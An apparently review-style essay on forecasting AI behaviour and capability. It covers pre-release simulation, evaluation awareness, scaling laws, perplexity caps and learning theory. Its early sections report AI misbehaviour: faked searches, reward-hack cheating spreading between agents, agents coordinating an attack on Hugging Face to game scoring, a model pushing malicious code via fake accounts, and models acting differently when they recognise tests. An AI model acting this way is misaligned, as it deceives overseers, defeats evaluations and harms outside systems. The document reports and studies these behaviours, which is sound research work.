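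The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to technical differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. They also found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The search did not require anyone to think of the fault beforehand, though this is a single success with a fairly common fault.

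Agents are harder to test before release because a single job may involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files and sending requests to other computers, and each result depends on the state of the outside world. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the actions. When the simulator had little information, a model asked to tell real agent sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, after they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, records of past results and read-only access to some services.

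Outsiders can do this without a company's private data, but less accurately. When the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

This method is an advance in prediction because it gives numerical forecasts, before release, of how often a model will behave in particular ways. But it runs the new model on old conversations, so it can't cover uses that the new model will make possible. It also can't reliably find very rare disasters, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including something that happens once in ten million.

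### When the model recognises the test

Models are also less likely to recognise a test built from old conversations than an invented one. This is an advantage because a model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently when it isn't.

To measure how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues showed records of its work to other copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies recognised about 99% or more of the records from every conventional test. They mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests, and the rate was about the same for simulated conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as questions phrased like an exam.

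A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested. In tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with about 0.02% of real conversations. There was no such mention in ordinary tests of ability, such as fixing bugs. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in its activations.

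Because of evaluation awareness, testers may learn very little from a large test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, only about 100 of them show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. If the model is used a million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. The tester cannot tell this from the results, because neither kind of trial shows any failures.

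It is already hard to tell whether models are getting safer, because they may behave better when they realise they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. Customers should see the same improvement if it came from training, but may see none if the models were responding to the test.

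A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation damaged the security of real systems, so developers can't safely ignore what a model does when it believes that nothing is real.

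### Agents that copy one another

Most tests examine one copy of a model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Agents that behave well alone may not behave well in a group.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but agents could also cheat by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could also open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI models.

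| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team file, and instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

A developer who tested this model on its own would have expected about 7% of agents to cheat. Even a very precise measurement of that figure would not have revealed the 94% rate in the other case, where the weights and the rule against cheating were the same and only the file was different.

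An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the agent a method that works. Vaid considers both explanations, and both seem to play a part. When the only change was an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying was still common, which suggests that seeing the method matters as well. The instructions also mattered. When Vaid removed the sentence about acceptance from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.

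In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept this share to 12%.

These results do not apply to every model or every kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody yet knows how often a first cheat appears in the teams of agents that companies run.

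Even slight copying between agents makes the statistics of testing unreliable. The bound of 3 in 10,000 holds only if each use is independent of the others. If one agent's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail, a failure rate measured on agents working alone does not predict the team's rate, and failures that would have been spread over a month can happen in one afternoon.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, with each agent in its own sealed-off environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The reason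 they gave most often in their reasoning was to find out how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program.

The test was designed to measure whether an agent could break into a given program, not whether a thousand agents would organise themselves and attack another company. An agent's score would not have helped predict such an attack. Each agent was supposed to be a separate trial, but the agents had found a way to communicate.

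### What assurance rests on now

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. No single test can support so broad an argument. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, and that abilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

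METR reviewed this argument, and its best guess in October was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but removed nothing.

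It makes sense to rely mainly on capability tests, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack, nobody needs to predict whether it would attempt one. Testers can also make these tests easier than ordinary use by removing safeguards and allowing extra attempts. A model that fails even then will probably fail under ordinary conditions too, unless it was hiding what it could do. There is no equivalent test for a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

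But limited capabilities may already offer less assurance. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August report expressed less confidence about this danger than before, partly because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests for it. Once a model passes the hardest test available, its developer can't use that test to show that the model is incapable, and has to base the case for safety on what the model will choose to do.

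## Predicting performance from scale

A test can only measure a model that already exists, but scaling laws let developers predict a model's average error before they train it. These formulas have given the field its most successful quantitative predictions. However, most people want to know what the model will be able to do, not its average error.

### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers call the average error the loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A model is shown the start of the sentence "I really like chocolate", and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 100% gives an error of zero. The loss is the average of these errors over every token in the test text.

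Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from finite data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these extra errors shrink as the model and the data grow.

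The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

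| Model | Weights | Tokens | Extra error from size | Extra error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla has the lower loss. The hypothetical model in the last row would need 100 times as much computation as Chinchilla to lower the loss by another 0.12.

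Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. An earlier scaling law, published in 2020 by an OpenAI team that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had encouraged that mistake by favouring large models with relatively little training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the team had extrapolated from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per weight, whereas the rule of thumb since Chinchilla has been about 20. Many developers now deliberately use far more than 20, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run.

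### Fitting small runs to forecast large ones

To fit such a formula, a laboratory trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and records the final loss of each. DeepMind trained more than 400. The laboratory then computes the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit these results, and predicts the loss of the model it wants to build by entering that model's size and amount of training text.

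The most famous forecast of this kind was for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the company fitted a simpler curve, relating loss only to computing power, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to forecast the model's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was excluded from the training data, and the forecast was very accurate.

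Forecasts are not always as accurate when they extend far beyond the training runs they are based on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the Chinchilla formula to only the DeepMind runs that used less computing power, then using it to predict the larger runs, the largest of which used 50 times as much as any run in the fit. The formula had fitted the complete data well, but its forecasts got worse as the difference in computing power grew. OpenAI's forecast was probably easier because the company kept to one method and a single series of increasingly large models, whereas the Chinchilla formula has to cover every combination of model size and amount of data.

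The published Chinchilla coefficients were also slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's graphs and found that the formula did not fit it. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind's paper had rounded the coefficients enough to bias the results. It also gave margins of error so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Formulas that give nearly the same loss for existing models can still give different estimates of how much improvement is left. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's own loss at 1.97 instead of 1.94, but it raises E, the lowest loss the formula allows, from 1.69 to about 1.82. Chinchilla's loss could therefore fall by at most another 0.16, rather than 0.25.

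The practical advice has held up better than the coefficients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms. When the exponents a and b are about equal, the best number of tokens per weight stays nearly the same at every budget, and the corrected values are closer to equal than the original ones. Other scaling laws may be less robust. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting could change conclusions significantly, and that many papers left out details needed to repeat the work.

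A scaling law also assumes that the developer keeps using the same methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated this year's models.

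The Chinchilla formula relates loss to model size and data, not to time, so that isn't a failure of the formula. But better methods change its coefficients, and it can't predict when they will arrive. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against computing power, which would help show how much of the improvement came from using more of it. At Anthropic, methods seem to have mattered a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

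### From loss to a particular skill

A model's loss is an average over many tokens, and it hardly reflects the few that matter for a skill such as multiplication. A developer who has forecast the loss exactly still has to forecast the error on those few tokens and then convert that error into a success rate.

Many skills require getting every step in a sequence right. The table shows what happens in a ten-step calculation if any single mistake makes the answer wrong and mistakes are independent.

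| Chance of getting a step right | Error per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the error per step falls by only a third of a percentage point, but the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. A forecaster who knew the number of steps and the chance of getting each one right could calculate the last column in advance. But nobody knows how many steps a real job, such as repairing a program, will take, and a good model will correct some of its own mistakes.

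Scoring can also hide progress. If a test gives no credit for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten, a model can improve a great deal before its score rises. A small model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero. When OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, it left out the 15 hardest and grouped the rest by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

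Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no other answer more than 25%. A larger model gives the right answer 40%, but what it has learned also raises the probability of one wrong answer to 45%. The error on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

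A model can even have a lower loss than another and be less accurate on the same questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, one model might get nine of ten yes-or-no questions right with 99% confidence and be just as confident about the one it gets wrong. A second model gets eight right with 80% confidence and gives the right answer a 40% probability on the other two. The second model has the lower loss, 0.36 against 0.47, because the first model's one confident mistake adds so much to its loss.

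Predictors that rate individual tasks on ability scales avoid some of these problems, but they need the test results of a finished model.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected tasks on which small language models did little better than guessing but models above a certain size did much better. They called these skills emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. This worried people who think about safety, because dangerous skills might appear just as unpredictably.

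Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps resulted largely from the scoring method. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. They could also make image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Their reply explains many of the jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews later work, concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A score that improves smoothly is also not always the one that matters. A bank can't use an account number with nine of its ten digits right, so for the bank the ability does arrive late and quickly. A remark quoted in the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* makes a similar complaint, that GPT-3's impact had nothing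 to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth improvement that a forecaster could have extended. On the others, models with lower loss scored worse, or scores rose and then fell, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

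Small choices in how researchers set up their measurements also changed the results. Two training datasets looked equally good for one task when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one dataset looked much better when they measured it on code. A test of common sense gave an irregular pattern in one study and a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

A large developer could probably do better than 39%. Lourie and colleagues point out that one test that had shown no trend did show one in a study whose models covered a wider range of losses, and they expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Loss is quite a good guide to ability among closely related models. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size and design,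 but developers keep changing the data.

ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, shows how fast a skill can improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. A forecaster at that point would have had almost nothing but scores near zero to work with. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. At the rate that Cotra and colleagues calculated, the loss of OpenAI's models would have fallen by only about 0.1 in those eight months. The same model scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on the software around the model, which has no effect on its loss.

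### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula describes only pre-training, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of the four capability measures it compared had sped up around the time developers began using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length.

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws too. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It is an S-shaped curve in which the share of problems a model solves starts low, climbs and then levels off. They fitted it to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, and it predicted the second half well. But they measured success on problems like those in the training set, so a developer can't use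 their curve to predict how much a model trained on mathematics will improve at, say, running a shop.

A more recent study, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models improve without any fall in loss. It covers 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measures their abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models gained 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, allowing for uncertainty) came with time rather than with lower loss. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code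 or on web text. Ivanov isn't sure that they hold for the leading companies' closed models, which undergo more reinforcement learning.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

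Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and remains informative even when models get every question right on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which might give them some warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities to appear when a model's loss on OpenAI's code falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki did not specify what the further abilities would be, so his forecast would be hard to disprove. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear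 at which loss.

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it would make a poor limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on its own version of the Epoch index.

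| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be able to do, but not the most. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, calculated the scores, but a bias towards Claude wouldn't explain these differences because all the models compared are OpenAI's.

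Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be too easy to get around. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his argument that developers could change how they finish pre-training so that the loss looks worse but the final product is just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

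Finally, he objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a carelessly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. He would keep loss as an early warning but add a measure of ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

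Kaplan argues convincingly that loss can't serve as the only limit, but there is still a case for using it as one of several. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, but they would support even the simple version because they think auditors would probably notice the most blatant tricks. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that it would slow progress for long, since they think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

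### What the formulas leave out

Scaling laws have no variable for how a model tends to behave, so developers could forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know whether it will flatter its users or cheat on its tests.

Kaplan does report a link between a model's size and its propensity for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic post-trained four models at about the same time and scored them with an automated audit, in which lower scores meant less misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67. Kaplan suggests that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. But he calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

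Four models are too few to establish a scaling law, and the pattern can also reverse. Training on insecure code caused much broader misalignment in GPT-4o than in the smaller GPT-4o mini. Whether a larger model behaves better or worse seems to depend on what its developers train it to do. The Chinchilla formula can't account for this because D counts training tokens regardless of what the text contains.

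## Mathematical theories of learning

Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in scaling laws from a description of the data and the network. Simon and colleagues list this calculation among ten open problems that they expect a theory of learning to solve within a decade. Several groups are trying to build such a theory, to derive what a network learns instead of measuring it afterwards. Learning mechanics describes the course of training, and singular learning theory describes how the error changes as a trained network's weights vary slightly. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is trying to calculate a network's behaviour directly from its weights.

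### Learning mechanics

Researchers in learning mechanics treat training much as physicists treat motion. Forces move an object through space, and in a similar way the error moves the weights through the range of possible settings. Simon and colleagues see five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks get easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, much as a gas does when it has a huge number of molecules.
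- Some overall quantities follow simple laws, including the scaling laws.
- Theorists can work out how certain training settings should change with a network's size.
- Networks with different designs often learn nearly the same thing. For example, image generators of quite different designs produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the error curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the error along this direction is a parabola with curvature *c*, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is η. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*c*. If η*c* is 1.5, each step overshoots the bottom but leaves the weights half as far from it. If η*c* is 2.5, each step leaves them one and a half times as far away, so the distance keeps growing. Training on a parabola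 therefore becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02.

When researchers trained three types of network on small photographs, using the whole dataset for every step, the sharpness rose to about this limit of 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops rising, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

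### A network that learns in steps

The best-known solved example is a linear network with two layers of weights (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*). A linear network only multiplies and adds, so it can't represent complicated rules. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used this network to study how a learner might pick up facts about living things. The input names an item and the output lists its properties.

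A slightly extended version of one of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits these facts into four patterns and gives each a strength. The pattern that all the items share has a strength of 2.65, and the difference between animals and plants has 1.73. The difference between the canary and the salmon has a strength of 1, as does the difference between the oak and the rose.

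The network represents each pattern using a weight *a* in one layer and a weight *b* in the other, so its current version of the pattern has strength *u* = *a* × *b*. If both weights start out small and equal, *u* grows according to

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Here *s* is the pattern's true strength, *t* is training time and τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Growth is very slow at first, because changing one layer's weight has little effect while the other's is close to zero. It stops when *u* reaches *s*, because there is nothing left to learn about that pattern. For each pattern, *u* therefore stays small for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns strong patterns first.

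The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned if every *u* starts at 0.001. The last column is the network's score for "a salmon can fly", which should be 0.

| Training time (in units of τ) | Shared by all | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | "A salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
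| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

At time 3, the network has learned that a salmon is an animal and that one of the two animals flies, but it hasn't fully separated the two animals. The theory predicts this temporary mistake as well as the final result. The network learns in steps because it has two layers of weights. A network with one layer can represent exactly the same facts, but it learns every pattern at the same relative rate and has learned 63% of each by time 1.

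Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulated networks that learned 32 items with 1,000 properties each. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and even for a nonlinear network. They warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which applies similar methods to a simplified model of text prediction, states that the exact solution requires inputs that don't overlap, a squared measure of error and small starting weights.

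For a linear network, theorists can also calculate what happens when the inputs shift. Suppose two cues always appear together in training, and one has values twice as large as the other's. If the weights start near zero, the larger cue also gets twice the weight, so it contributes four times as much to the answer (80% versus 20%). When the cues later disagree, the network's answer will mostly follow the larger one.

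Nobody could make this kind of prediction for the agent that ignored the coin. That agent had to learn to recognise coins and walls from pixels, which a linear network cannot do. Simon and colleagues report solutions for a few special cases of nonlinear learning, but no general method.

### Infinitely wide networks

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. In a very wide network, theorists can describe the units as a population without following each one, and this description often becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. To keep the signals from growing without bound, they have to make the starting weights smaller as the network gets wider, and how much smaller affects what the network learns.

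The usual rule for setting a network's initial weights scales them in proportion to 1/√width. As the width approaches infinity, each weight hardly moves during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this lazy training. Each training example affects the answer to a new input according to how similar the two inputs are, as measured by a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel. Theorists can use the kernel and the data to accurately predict a lazy network's average error on new examples.

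Lazy networks don't develop new internal representations, so they often need far more data than real networks do. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning, so the theory may still be useful there. In principle, the theory could help explain effects such as emergent misalignment, but nobody has yet used it to forecast one.

If theorists instead shrink the last layer in proportion to 1/width, the weights have to move further and the network's internal representations adapt to the data, which is called rich training. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell. The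 developer's choice of scale can therefore affect what kind of solution a network finds, even with the same data and design.

Real networks have finite widths, so the infinite-width theory is useful only if they behave like infinitely wide ones. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tested this by comparing networks of different widths in the rich regime. Early in training, wide networks had nearly the same average error and gave nearly the same answers to individual test inputs. On a simple set of photographs, this held throughout training. On harder photographs and on language, the differences grew during training, and narrower networks did systematically worse. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not make up for this. The infinite limit is therefore least accurate for fully trained language models, whose behavior developers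 most want to predict.

### Copying settings from small models to large ones

The most widely used result of this theory is a way to choose training settings. A learning rate that is too high makes training collapse, and one that is too low wastes computing power. Developers can't afford to try dozens of learning rates on a huge model, and the best rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In one experiment with ordinary settings, the best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between networks 256 and 8,192 units wide.

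*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the solution with a sum. If someone adds up *n* random numbers that average zero and have a typical size of 1, the total has a typical size of √*n*. To bring it back to about 1, they multiply it by 0.1 when *n* is 100 and by 0.01 when *n* is 10,000. But if they write the multiplier as α/√*n*, the best α is 1 in both cases, so they can find α using the smaller sum. A set of rules called muP (maximal update parametrisation) does the same for a network's settings. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a network four times as wide uses a quarter of the learning rate in its hidden layers.

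The researchers tested muP on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights, then copied them to the large model. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. However, the comparison model mistakenly used a different method of tracking word positions, and the muP model used more precise arithmetic, so the settings may not account for the whole difference.

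Later work extended the rules from width to depth, the number of layers. With the depth rule used in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers, whereas without the rule it fell from 0.016 to 0.008. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports good results on a different type of language model with up to 1.88 billion weights, although the predicted rate was not quite the best for the deepest models.

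It is less clear why muP works. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), nobody had previously proved that the best learning rate stabilises as networks with several layers get wider. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the small model must be similar enough to the large one to have the same best settings, but if the two behaved identically, nobody would need the large one. The best settings must therefore stabilise at a much smaller width than the network's behaviour does, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

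Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's main assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. They measured how strongly each update to the weights lines up with the inputs. In theory, this alignment should have an effect that depends on the network's width throughout training, but the dependence soon disappeared. After that, weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept networks of different widths learning at similar rates. Kosson and colleagues got most of muP's benefit just by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

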